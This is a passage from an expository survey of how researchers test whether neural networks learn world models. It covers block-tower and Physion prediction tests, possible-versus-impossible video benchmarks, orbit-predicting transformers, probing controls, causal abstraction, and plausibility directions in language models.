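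As with Battaglia and colleagues' delicately balanced tower, people thought that most of the stable towers would fall, though they were nearly always right about the unstable ones. The simulation did the same, because uncertainty about the blocks' positions causes many more mistakes about stable towers than about unstable ones. A four-block tower has three joints where one block rests on another. Suppose that the uncertainty gives each joint a 20% chance of coming out wrong in any run, so that a sound joint fails or a bad one holds. A stable tower stands only if all three joints hold, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of runs. A tower with one bad joint stands only if that joint and the other two all hold, which happens in 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 13%, of runs.

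The networks didn't show this asymmetry. Zhang and colleagues also trained some on only 1,000 pictures, which lowered their accuracy to 69–73%, close to people's. These networks were still about equally good at stable and unstable towers. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the amount of noise in the simulation to match people's accuracy, so its overall agreement with people isn't surprising, but a network with similar accuracy didn't reproduce people's pattern of mistakes.

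This is good evidence that people's judgments allow for uncertainty about where the blocks are, but weaker evidence that people simulate how the blocks will move. In these towers, a joint holds if the combined centre of mass of everything above it lies over the block below. A viewer could apply that rule to uncertain positions, without imagining any movement, and would make the same kind of mistake. However, people can also answer questions about which way the blocks will fall, and the rule can't be used to predict that.

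### Physion and the trained readout

*Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended the task to eight kinds of scene: falling dominoes, stacks, collisions, containers, dropped objects, linked objects, rolling or sliding objects, and cloth draped over things. In every scene, the viewer predicts, yes or no, whether a red object will touch a yellow one by the time everything comes to rest. The answer can depend on whether a tower collapses, a bowl holds a ball or a ring is attached to a post.

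Bear and colleagues recruited 800 people, 100 for each kind of scene. After ten practice trials with feedback, each person watched the first 1.5 seconds of 150 films and predicted whether the objects would touch. On average, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers deliberately included some films whose outcome was hard or impossible to predict from the opening, because correct answers on these would suggest that a network was using a cue that gave away the outcome.

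Most of the networks couldn't answer the question directly, because they had learned to recognise objects or predict video. Researchers therefore add a readout, which is like a probe except that it gives the answer to the task. In Physion this is a logistic regression:

P(touch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *p* + *v* · *q* + *b*)))

Here *p* contains the activations for the part of the film the network has seen, and *q* contains the activations it predicts for the rest. The researchers fit the weights *w* and *v* and the constant *b* to 1,000 films of each kind with known outcomes, leaving the network unchanged.

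The readout can supply knowledge that the network lacks. A network might record how far apart the red and yellow objects are but have learned nothing about falling or rolling. From 1,000 labelled films, the readout could learn that objects that start close together usually end up touching. The combined system would then beat chance, although its only link between the opening and the outcome would be a feature-based mapping that the experimenters fitted in the readout. People had only ten practice films from which to learn such a link.

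Bear and colleagues checked for this by fitting the readout on different inputs. The vision networks did as well with *p* alone as with both *p* and *q*, so their predictions of what would happen next added nothing useful, and any success they had came from cues in the opening. Accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points when the readout received activations from the whole film, including the ending, so the networks could detect some contacts that they couldn't predict.

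Another group of networks received the exact positions of the particles making up each object instead of images. They learned how the particles move and needed no trained readout, because the researchers could check whether the two objects came close enough to touch in the predicted scene. The best of these networks, which grouped the particles into objects, was about as accurate as people across the eight kinds of scene. Two others that didn't group the particles were at chance on the dominoes. Networks can evidently learn to simulate a variety of scenes, but these had information about hidden surfaces and exact shapes that no viewer has. Bear and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty for the vision networks was extracting the physical scene from the images.

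More accurate networks tended to make more humanlike errors, but none agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. Some of the agreement may reflect how hard each film is to predict, since a direct collision is easier for almost any competent system to predict than a cloth sliding off a box.

### Following a hidden ball

Prediction tests can also hide the moving object. In Mental-Pong, a ball crosses a screen and disappears behind a rectangle, and the player has to move a paddle to intercept it. The ball is visible for about 1.2 seconds and then hidden for about 0.9 seconds. Experimenters had recorded neurons in the frontal cortex of monkeys playing this game. Researchers later compared the neurons with two kinds of recurrent network, one that tracked the ball's position while it was hidden and one that predicted only where it would end up. The networks that tracked the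 ball matched the neurons better.

Both kinds of network had trained on the game itself. In *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation* (2023), Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues tested networks that had never encountered it. Most had learned to predict Physion scenes, and some had learned from videos of human actions instead. One group predicted pixels, and another represented a scene as a fixed number of objects. A third group combined an encoder (a network that turns images into activations), already trained on photographs or videos, with a small component that learned to predict the encoder's next activations. For comparison, the researchers also tested encoders without this component, whose activations stayed fixed once the ball disappeared.

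Nayebi and colleagues then fitted a linear map from each network's activations to the activity of 1,889 recorded neurons and scored it on data left out of the fitting. They also fitted maps from the ball's true position and velocity.

| Source of the predictions | Score |
|---|---|
| VC-1 or R3M (video encoders) with a prediction component | 46–49% |
| The same encoders without it | 19–25% |
| Encoders trained on photographs, with a prediction component | At most 30% |
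| Networks that predict pixels | 14–25% |
| Networks with a fixed number of objects | 14–23% |
| The ball's true position | 51% |
| The ball's true position and velocity | 61% |

The linear map is another trained readout, but it can't explain the advantage of the prediction component, because no map could make fixed activations follow a moving ball. Changing activations aren't enough either. Encoders trained on photographs did much worse with the same kind of component, and one video encoder, VIP, also did badly. The successful combinations of encoder and prediction component contained information that changed in much the same way as the hidden ball's position and velocity.

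On Physion, by contrast, pixel-predicting networks were the most accurate, at 61% to 63%, compared with about 74% for people on this version of the test. Adding a prediction component to an encoder made little difference. Across all the networks, accuracy on Physion did not reliably correlate with how well the activations tracked the hidden ball (a correlation of −0.24). FitVid, one of the best networks on Physion, predicted that the Mental-Pong ball would stay still.

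Only VC-1 with a prediction component did reasonably well on both the monkey data and people's errors in Physion. Physion and Mental-Pong differ in several ways, so occlusion isn't necessarily what separated the networks. But Physion's test films showed new examples of familiar kinds of scene, while Mental-Pong was a new kind of scene, and doing well on Physion didn't predict doing well on Mental-Pong.

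### Possible and impossible events

A third kind of test avoids the trained readout by measuring surprise. Developmental psychologists devised it for babies, who can't say what they expect. They show babies an event that obeys the laws of physics and a similar one that breaks them, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If babies look longer at the impossible event, it has presumably violated their expectations. Babies might also look longer at a scene because they prefer it, so experimenters usually begin with trials that familiarise the babies with the display.

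For a network that predicts video, the counterpart of looking time is prediction error. The network receives part of a clip, predicts what comes next, and then receives the actual continuation:

surprise = distance between predicted and actual continuation

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by filling in missing parts of videos. V-JEPA predicts the activations that an encoder would produce for the missing part, rather than its pixels, so it can ignore details such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. The researchers tested it without further training, and its original training had included nothing from the tests.

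Prediction error also depends on how busy a video is. A possible scene with a waving flag might produce more error than an impossible one with a plain background. Researchers therefore compare closely matched videos, and Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, use sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick obstacle:

| | Ball rolls straight on | Ball changes direction |
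|---|---|---|
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |
| Brick in the way | Impossible | Possible |

A network whose surprise rises at every change of direction will be right about the first row and wrong about the second, for a score of 50%. A network whose surprise rises at every brick will also score 50%, since it will rate the two videos in each row alike and have to guess between them. To do better, a network has to connect the ball's path with the presence of the brick, much as in the gate task.

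*IntPhys 2* uses 1,416 computer-generated videos to test whether models can detect violations of four rules: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other. An obstacle or the camera's movement hides the important part of each video. The researchers asked vision-language models whether a video was plausible and used the surprise measure for networks that predict video. The table gives accuracy on the main set and on the older, simpler IntPhys.

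| | *IntPhys 2* | IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4% | – |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | – |
| Cosmos-4B | 49.4% | 85.4% |

Chance is 50%, and the networks' small advantages over it are doubtful because each network's score is its best from about a dozen runs with different settings. The human score, by contrast, is a majority vote among three viewers. On a separate set of videos that each network attempted only once, scores ranged from 49% to 56%. These networks all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores may not reflect what current ones can do. Video was still the hardest format in the 2026 CogGym comparison, however.

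V-JEPA's fall from 98% to 54% is hard to attribute to a poor grasp of physics alone. The newer videos are more realistic, and objects stay hidden for longer. Some of the video networks handle only 16 frames at a time, so they may lose track of an object before it should reappear. They would then fail to detect that it is missing, even if they had learned that objects don't vanish. Vision-language models had a related problem, since most of them became less accurate when they received more frames.

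A network can also score well without predicting precisely where an object will be. Its measured surprise may rise when a ball fails to reappear only because it predicted that some ball would emerge somewhere. A more demanding test would have the ball emerge at the wrong height or a second too late, and check whether surprise grows with the size of the discrepancy.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

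The astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would go. Isaac Newton later explained why they move this way, with a law of gravity that applies to many other problems as well. The force between a sun and a planet is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns this law.

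They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of planetary positions. It accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in new systems. This alone isn't very impressive, because planets move so little between observations. By the paper's figures, predicting that a planet will stay where it is removes 99.8% of the squared error from always guessing the middle of its orbit. But the transformer was also accurate further ahead. At the longest interval tested, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

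To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on small amounts of data about other quantities. A network that already represents masses, positions and velocities should need only a few examples to learn something that depends on them. They showed it the true force on planets in our solar system at 1% of the time points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

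The second test was somewhat unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but the transformer couldn't have worked out that mass from the positions, because it hardly affects the orbit. The simple method that Vafa and colleagues used for comparison received the true masses, and it recovered Newton's law every time. They did include two true force values from each test system in the transformer's further training. In principle that is enough to account for the effect of mass, but the transformer would have had to learn a separate adjustment for each system. The solar system test doesn't have this problem, because the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet, so it is better evidence that the transformer wasn't using Newton's law.

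Three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also given a small test. Each received a planet's positions at 450 time points and ten true force values, labelled only "outcomes" in the prompt, and had to fill in the remaining force values. Most of the answers were poor. The models' training text surely included the law of gravity, but they apparently didn't recognise that it applied.

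The paper's experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict well with an incomplete model. Networks trained to predict the next move chose a legal one more than 99% of the time. After further training to report the whole board, they often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on the reported board frequently matched those on the real one. Different boards can allow the same moves, so training a network to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish between them. The networks had still learned something general. A transformer trained first to predict moves could then learn to identify which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

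*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit transformer failed partly because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. The transformer therefore had to learn that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate a force.

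They trained new transformers on simpler systems, each with one planet and a fixed sun, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates. They then varied how many past positions each transformer could use, and trained probes to read off either the force or the dimensions of the ellipse. The table gives the R² of the best probes.

| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
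| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a transformer can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With only two, it needs something closer to Newton's method. For a short interval Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the sun. The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so a transformer that predicts accurately from two positions has to calculate something very close to the force. Finding the force in the activations is therefore less surprising than it might seem. Still, the result shows that the same kind of network, trained on the same orbits, can represent them in different ways.

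The transformer with 100 positions was also the more accurate predictor, because a long history reduces the effect of small errors. Choosing by accuracy would therefore have favoured the network that represents the shape of the orbit over the one that represents the force producing it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would work better in unfamiliar situations. One could test this by giving the planet a sudden push partway through its orbit. Two positions after the push would be enough to predict the next one from the force, but a history of 100 would mix positions from the ellipses before and after the push.

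### Scenes that reveal how a network predicts

Varying the number of objects can make a prediction test harder to pass without simulation. The trend in accuracy across these numbers is more informative than the accuracy at any one of them. In the tower example, a noisy simulation leaves a stable tower standing in 64% of runs with two joints, 51% with three and 41% with four, so its accuracy should fall gradually as the tower grows, as people's did. A network that predicts equally well at every height it trained on, then drops to chance at the next, is more likely to be using a mapping. For networks trained on internet videos, nobody knows exactly which heights were familiar, so experimenters also need combinations that are unlikely to appear in any video, such as alternating plates and oranges.

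Hiding part of the scene is most useful when something happens out of sight. For example, a viewer might see a wall, then a screen that covers it, then a ball that rolls behind the screen. A viewer who extends the ball's last visible path would predict that it emerges on the far side, while one who simulates the scene with the wall would predict that it bounces back. Experimenters can also ask where the ball is at several moments while it is hidden. A simulation gives these intermediate positions, but a mapping from where the ball disappears to where it comes out does not.

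Predicting a distant outcome tests a network's mental model only if the outcome depends on what happens in between. A marble released inside a bowl will end up at the bottom whatever path it takes, so predicting this 300 frames ahead requires no simulation. If the marble instead bounces off three pins into a left or right tray, a slight difference at the first pin can change which tray it lands in. However, a network with a fairly good model may still fail this test because its errors accumulate. Some of Liu and colleagues' transformers made only small errors at first but eventually predicted that the planet would fall into the sun or fly off into space. Adding noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. Measuring how accuracy declines with each step or bounce is therefore better than testing a single distant outcome.

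Finally, the scenes should include some that a noisy simulation gets wrong, such as balanced towers that look precarious. When Zhang and colleagues placed the load on a block 40 centimetres off centre, 10 centimetres from the edge, people and the simulation consistently predicted that the tower would fall. LeNet judged 93% of these towers correctly. Because the balance rule could produce the same mistake, experimenters should also have the network predict which way the tower will fall and how far away the top block will land. If small shifts in the blocks' positions make the tower fall to the left in 14 of 20 runs and leave it standing in the other six, a network that simulates should predict that the tower will fall to the left and that the top block will land on that side, even though the real tower would stand.

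## Finding the model inside the network

The behavioural tests described so far can make it unlikely that a network's answers come from a lookup table or a feature-based mapping, but they can't show where in the network a model is or whether the answers depend on it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the example of a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They think it is unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game, so they define a world model by what is inside a network rather than by the network's accuracy.

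### A robot vacuum cleaner and its floor plan

Their main illustration is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner around a living room, using a camera. The definition has four main parts:

- The world *W* is the real living room.
- The observation *X* is the camera image of it.
- The activations *Z* are the numbers at some layer of the network, partway between the image and the signals to the motors.
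- The model *M* is a simplified description of the world, here the robot's position on a floor plan.

There are two ways to get *M*. A person with a tape measure can work it out from the room itself, using a rule *φ*. Alternatively, the camera can turn the room into an image, the first part of the network can turn the image into activations, and a function *g* can read the position off the activations. The layer contains a world model if both routes give the same answer for every state *w* of the room:

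*g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*))) = *φ*(*w*)

Here *α* is the camera and *f*₁ is the first part of the network. If the robot is 2 metres from the left wall and 1 metre from the back wall, the tape measure gives (2, 1), and *g* should also give (2, 1). Close agreement is enough, because real networks are never exact.

Both *φ* and *g* have to be simple. As with any probe, a very powerful *g* could compute the position on its own. If *φ* could be anything, any quantity computed from the activations would count as a model of something. Li and colleagues suggest that *g* be a linear function, which makes it an ordinary linear probe, and that *φ* be a rule a person could understand.

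### Models that come too easily

Even with simple functions, a network can satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons. Li and colleagues therefore add further conditions.

A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read *M* straight from the input. Suppose the vacuum also receives its coordinates from a radio beacon. A linear probe will find the position in the activations, but it could also find the position in the input. Less obviously, a table of how often words occur near each other contains a rough linear model of some facts about the world, such as which capital belongs to which country. Other researchers have found linear maps of real places in the activations of language models, and Li and colleagues say more work is needed to show that the models learned these maps.

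Motion causes the same problem. A network that receives a ball's last two positions has also received its velocity, which is the difference between them divided by the time elapsed. A theorem by Floris Takens implies that a series of readings of one quantity usually contains the full state of the system that produced it. For a system described by *n* numbers, 2*n* + 1 readings are normally enough. A swinging pendulum is described by its angle and speed, so five readings of a single suitable quantity should be enough. Finding a pendulum's full state inside a network that receives such readings may therefore not show that the network worked it out.

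A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function could compute it from the output. If engineers train a robot vacuum to report its coordinates, the coordinates have to appear somewhere in the network before the output. Triplett and Kay trained their recurrent networks to output whether one variable causes another, so it isn't surprising that the activations contained the answer. Finding a vacuum's position in its activations would be more interesting if it had been trained only to clean the floor.

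Finally, a world model is *causal* only if the network's output depends on it. The vacuum's activations might record its position while the part of the network that drives the motors uses only a bump sensor, turning the robot whenever it hits something. The robot would clean the same way without the record. This could easily happen, because a layer with thousands of activations has so many linear combinations that one of them is likely to match some fact about the room.

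Li and colleagues also describe a model that does affect the output. In 2017, researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive text when they fixed this unit at one value and negative text when they fixed it at another. The unit doesn't determine which character comes next, so the model is causal but incomplete. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete one in a system like ChatGPT. They expect general-purpose networks to have at most local models, which work for only some kinds of input, and to combine them with rules of thumb. Networks trained on Othello, for example, seem to represent the board but also use unreliable shortcuts to choose moves.

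The definition covers only the present state of the world. A vacuum could satisfy it without being able to work out where it would be after turning left and driving a metre. Future prediction needs a rule that carries *M* forward in time and matches how the room really changes. In the gate task, the network must also remove ball A from *M* and run the altered scene forward, although no camera ever showed that scene. Nor does the definition require one representation to serve several kinds of question. A mental model in the sense used here has to do all of this, so a network can meet the definition and have only part of one.

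### Probes and their controls

To look for a world model, researchers train a probe to read *M* off the activations, usually one layer at a time. They then train the same kind of probe in conditions where it ought to fail. These invented figures show why several such controls are needed. Each probe has two answers to choose from, so guessing would be right half the time.

| What the probe learns from | Is the lamp on? | Which half of the room is the robot in? |
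|---|---|---|
| Activations | 98% | 95% |
| Camera image | 97% | 60% |
| Activations of an untrained network | 96% | 62% |
| Activations, with shuffled labels | 51% | 50% |

Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the activations and the property, so a probe can then succeed only by chance or by memorising cases. Both probes pass this control easily. But the lamp makes the whole image brighter, so a probe can detect it even if the network hasn't been trained. Only the robot's position meets the condition that the model be learned. It is useful to test probes on an untrained network as well as on the image, because the untrained network has as many activations as the trained one, whereas the image may have far more or fewer numbers than the layer.

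Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea of testing probes on random labels. They define a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

In one of their tests, a probe identified parts of speech about as accurately from random representations as from one layer of the language model ELMo, but it was much more selective with ELMo. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that linear probes tend to be selective and that more complicated probes tend to be less so because they can memorise more. In the invented example, the lamp and the position have nearly the same selectivity, 47 and 45 points, so selectivity can't replace the comparison with the raw input.

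*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an unusually clean result for networks that tracked simple properties of sequences, such as parity (whether a count is odd or even). Probes trained on the real parity labels were right at least 99.97% of the time, compared with 49.8% to 50.2% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Properties of physical scenes are rarely as clear-cut as parity.

A failed probe is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the property. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the network may represent it in a form that a linear probe can't recover. Suppose the network represents the vacuum's heading as a point on a circle. Headings of 359 and 1 degrees then lie close together, and a linear probe for the number of degrees will make large errors near them. Two linear probes, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, would recover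 the heading.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found this kind of circular arrangement in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2, two networks trained to fill in missing parts of videos. They trained probes at every layer to tell possible from impossible events in the IntPhys videos. In V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, then rose to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network. A moving ball's direction became readable at the same depth, but its speed was readable much earlier.

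A network with one model of the scene might use the ball's direction to judge whether an event is possible. But the two probes relied on almost unrelated combinations of activations, and Joseph and colleagues conclude that these networks represent physics separately for each task instead of keeping shared variables as a physics engine does. This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a ball that suddenly reverses is equally impossible whether it was moving left or right. A signal for impossibility therefore shouldn't line up with the signal for direction, even if the network uses direction to compute it. To settle the matter, researchers would have to change the network's representation of the ball's direction and see whether its judgment of the event changes.

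### From interventions to causal abstraction

In the earlier plates example, a multiple of the probe's weights was added to the activations. Another method, called an interchange intervention, copies activations from one run of the network into another. For the robot vacuum, researchers might run the network once with the robot near the left wall and once with it near the right wall. They then repeat the first run, replacing only the part of the activations that represents position with its value from the second. The camera still shows the left wall, but if the network uses this representation, the motors should respond as they would near the right wall.

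Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out the general form of such tests. They compare a network with an algorithm that might describe what it does. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms always gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the algorithm:

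translate(network after a change) = algorithm after the matching change

They illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. In a version with plates, the network receives the sizes of four plates. It has to say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect, that both contain plates of equal size or both contain plates of different sizes. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

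1. Check whether plates 1 and 2 are the same size, and call the result B₁.
2. Check whether plates 3 and 4 are the same size, and call the result B₂.
3. Answer yes if B₁ and B₂ agree, and no otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that implements this algorithm. One of its units becomes active when the first number is larger than the second, and another when the second is larger. Both are zero when the numbers are equal, so the pair of units corresponds to B₁. Suppose we take the values of these two units from a run in which plates 1 and 2 were 20 and 24 centimetres wide, and copy them into two other runs. The table shows the results.

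| Plate sizes in the run we change | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 25, 25 | Yes | No |
| 20, 20, 25, 28 | No | Yes |

The same copied activations change the answer from yes to no in one case and from no to yes in the other, as the algorithm predicts. Activations that only pushed the network toward "no" would not do this. For the same reason, the vacuum experiment is more convincing if the same change of position makes the robot turn left in some rooms and right in others, depending on the furniture.

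In trained networks, single units rarely correspond to steps of an algorithm. Geiger and others had earlier found the three-step algorithm in a trained network, but only after rotating the activations, which means replacing individual units with weighted combinations of units. Distributed alignment search trains this rotation to find combinations that have the predicted effects when exchanged.

It is hard to decide how much translation to allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a second version of the algorithm that computes B₁ but never uses it, because another step computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs. With a sufficiently contrived translation, this version still counts as implementing the original. Under that translation, setting B₁ also means rewriting the other step. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any translation is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions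 a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm even when the translation between the two is contrived, because the translation still identifies ways to control the network's behaviour. But they accept that such translations may not help predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child uses the three-step algorithm for shapes and faces, it should also work for arrows pointing up and down. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables found by linear methods helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira. For someone looking for a mental model, predicting behaviour on new inputs is the more useful standard, because a mental model is supposed to cope with new situations. This standard is also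 a reason to keep the translation simple, as Li and colleagues do with *g*.

### Unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, come closest to connecting a network's internals with human judgments of how the world works. They studied sentences about four kinds of event:

- **Probable:** someone chills a drink using ice.
- **Improbable:** someone chills a drink using snow.
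- **Impossible:** someone chills a drink using fire.
- **Inconceivable:** someone chills a drink using yesterday.

The impossible events break a law of nature, whereas the inconceivable ones don't make sense, because "yesterday" isn't the kind of thing that can chill a drink. According to an earlier estimate, sentences of all four kinds are about equally common in ordinary text, so a language model can't easily separate them by frequency.

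For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues took matched sentences and recorded the activations at the final full stop. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences:

*v* = average of (*r*₊ − *r*₋)

Here *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the activations for, for example, a probable and an impossible sentence. The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of activations. To classify a new pair of sentences, the researchers checked which sentence's activations lay further along *v*. They chose the layer by cross-validation, then tested the directions on sentences from three other studies. Some of these sentences described biologically impossible events, such as being born with two wings, while the original sentences had involved physics.

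They tested eleven language models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of OLMo 2 and two of Gemma 2. The largest had 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), which is small by current standards. For comparison, they also classified the sentences using the probability the model gave each one, the directions in which its activations varied most on ordinary text, and random directions.

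In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the difference directions did as well as or better than all three alternatives for every pair of categories tested. They separated even the most similar categories, such as improbable and impossible, with roughly 85% accuracy, according to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026). They also worked on sentences designed to mislead. "The laptop bought the teacher" has the same words as "The teacher bought the laptop", so a list of words isn't enough to tell them apart. In another pair, either a microscope or a traveller funds scientific research. "Microscope" fits the topic better but makes no sense, which led to systematic errors when sentences were classified by their probability.

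Results for the smaller models were mixed. It isn't clear that 2 billion parameters is a real threshold, because the study grouped models by size and had only six below 2 billion. Four of these were versions of GPT-2, a much older family, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

The distinctions appeared in much the same order across model size, layer depth and training time. Inconceivable events separated from the rest first, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also find the last distinction hard. Kauf et al. (2023) had already reported a gap between how language models handle possible versus impossible events and how they handle likely versus unlikely ones.

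#### The fit to human disagreement

People don't always agree about what is possible. To see whether the activations reflected this, Lepori and colleagues measured how far each sentence lay along three of the directions and used these numbers to predict the share of people who had chosen each category. They made each prediction for a sentence left out of the fitting. The table gives some of their examples for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Each figure is the actual or predicted share of people who called the event possible.

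| Someone is about to... | People | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

In these examples, predictions from the directions are off by an average of 0.08, compared with 0.37 for predictions from sentence probability. The researchers picked the examples as illustrations, but the directions also did better than the alternatives across three sets of human data, including at predicting which sentences would divide people. The fitted formula is a trained readout like the one in Physion, so some of the agreement with people could come from the fitting. But the formula used only three numbers, and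 it did worse with three random directions or three directions of greatest variation.

This fit to disagreement is better evidence than high accuracy would be, since there would be no reason for a rule that only caught obvious nonsense to place five days without sleep between five hours and five years. It still doesn't show how the network reaches its assessment. Lepori told Brown University that language models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". But the directions represent an assessment of the event, which doesn't include the drink, its temperature or the heat of the fire. A model of the situation could produce that assessment, and so could a detailed mapping from combinations of words to how plausible they are.

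The study also compared the directions with people's ratings of other sentences. The direction from probable to improbable correlated closely with how likely people thought an event was, and the direction from impossible to inconceivable correlated with how easy a sentence was to imagine. The direction from improbable to impossible matters most for physical constraints, but it was the hardest to interpret because it correlated with likelihood, ease of imagining, grammar and whether the sentence made sense. Lepori and colleagues suggest testing many kinds of physical violation separately, which would show more clearly which constraints the models represent.

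#### Steering the sentences

The evidence that the models use these directions is preliminary. Lepori and colleagues gave two of the models 30 unfinished sentences. As each model completed the sentences, they added a difference direction, multiplied by five, to its activations. Without the change, Gemma 2 completed "Someone fed the child with a" with phrases such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". With the impossible direction it produced "song" and "video game", and with the inconceivable direction "smile". Other completions didn't match the direction added. With the inconceivable direction, Llama 3.2 still completed a sentence about hitting a ball with ordinary objects: a hammer, a bat or a club.

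Across all the sentences, the unmodified model assigned lower probability to the completions as the direction changed from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. This is the expected order, but the size of the changes to the activations could also explain it. The researchers compared these results with completions generated without any change, but didn't report results for a random change of the same size. Activations for nonsensical sentences may differ more from those for ordinary sentences, which would make the inconceivable direction longer. Because the researchers added five times each direction, a longer one would disturb the model more, and this alone could make its text stranger.

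The experiment also changed what the models wrote, whereas the comparison with people was about judgments. A closer test would be to ask a model whether an event is possible and check whether moving its activations along the direction changes the answer. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) did something similar with two Qwen models. Moving activations along a plausibility direction could change the models' judgments of whether an argument was logically valid, even though validity doesn't depend on plausibility. The directions for validity and plausibility were substantially aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

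The event-plausibility study meets two of Li and colleagues' conditions fairly well and the third less well. The pairs with reordered words suggest that the distinction isn't simply present in the input. It also doesn't seem to be a simple consequence of the output, because the models were trained to predict words and the directions classify events better than the models' sentence probabilities do. Its effect on behaviour needs more evidence. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), a later study that controlled for sentence length and vocabulary, also leaves open whether the signal it found helps cause the model's judgments.

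### Unused information and unnatural activations

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in pictures. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' locations, but replacing those activations didn't affect the answer. Replacing the activations at the same locations in the middle layers did change the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

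One response is to delete the information and see whether the network performs worse. The deletion has to remove every copy, since the network may hold more than one, but little else, since removing too much would harm any network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work on deletion in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the network needed the information. If researchers delete one direction and performance doesn't change, they should train a new probe on what remains. If that probe succeeds, the network may have used another copy.

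Interventions can create a problem by producing activations that no real input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with two units whose activations, for real inputs, always lie within a circle of radius 1. Suppose one input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first unit's value from the first input with the second unit's value from the second gives (1, 1), which no real input produces because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found that activations differed from those of real inputs under three common kinds of intervention, including distributed alignment search and averaged differences like those Lepori and colleagues used.

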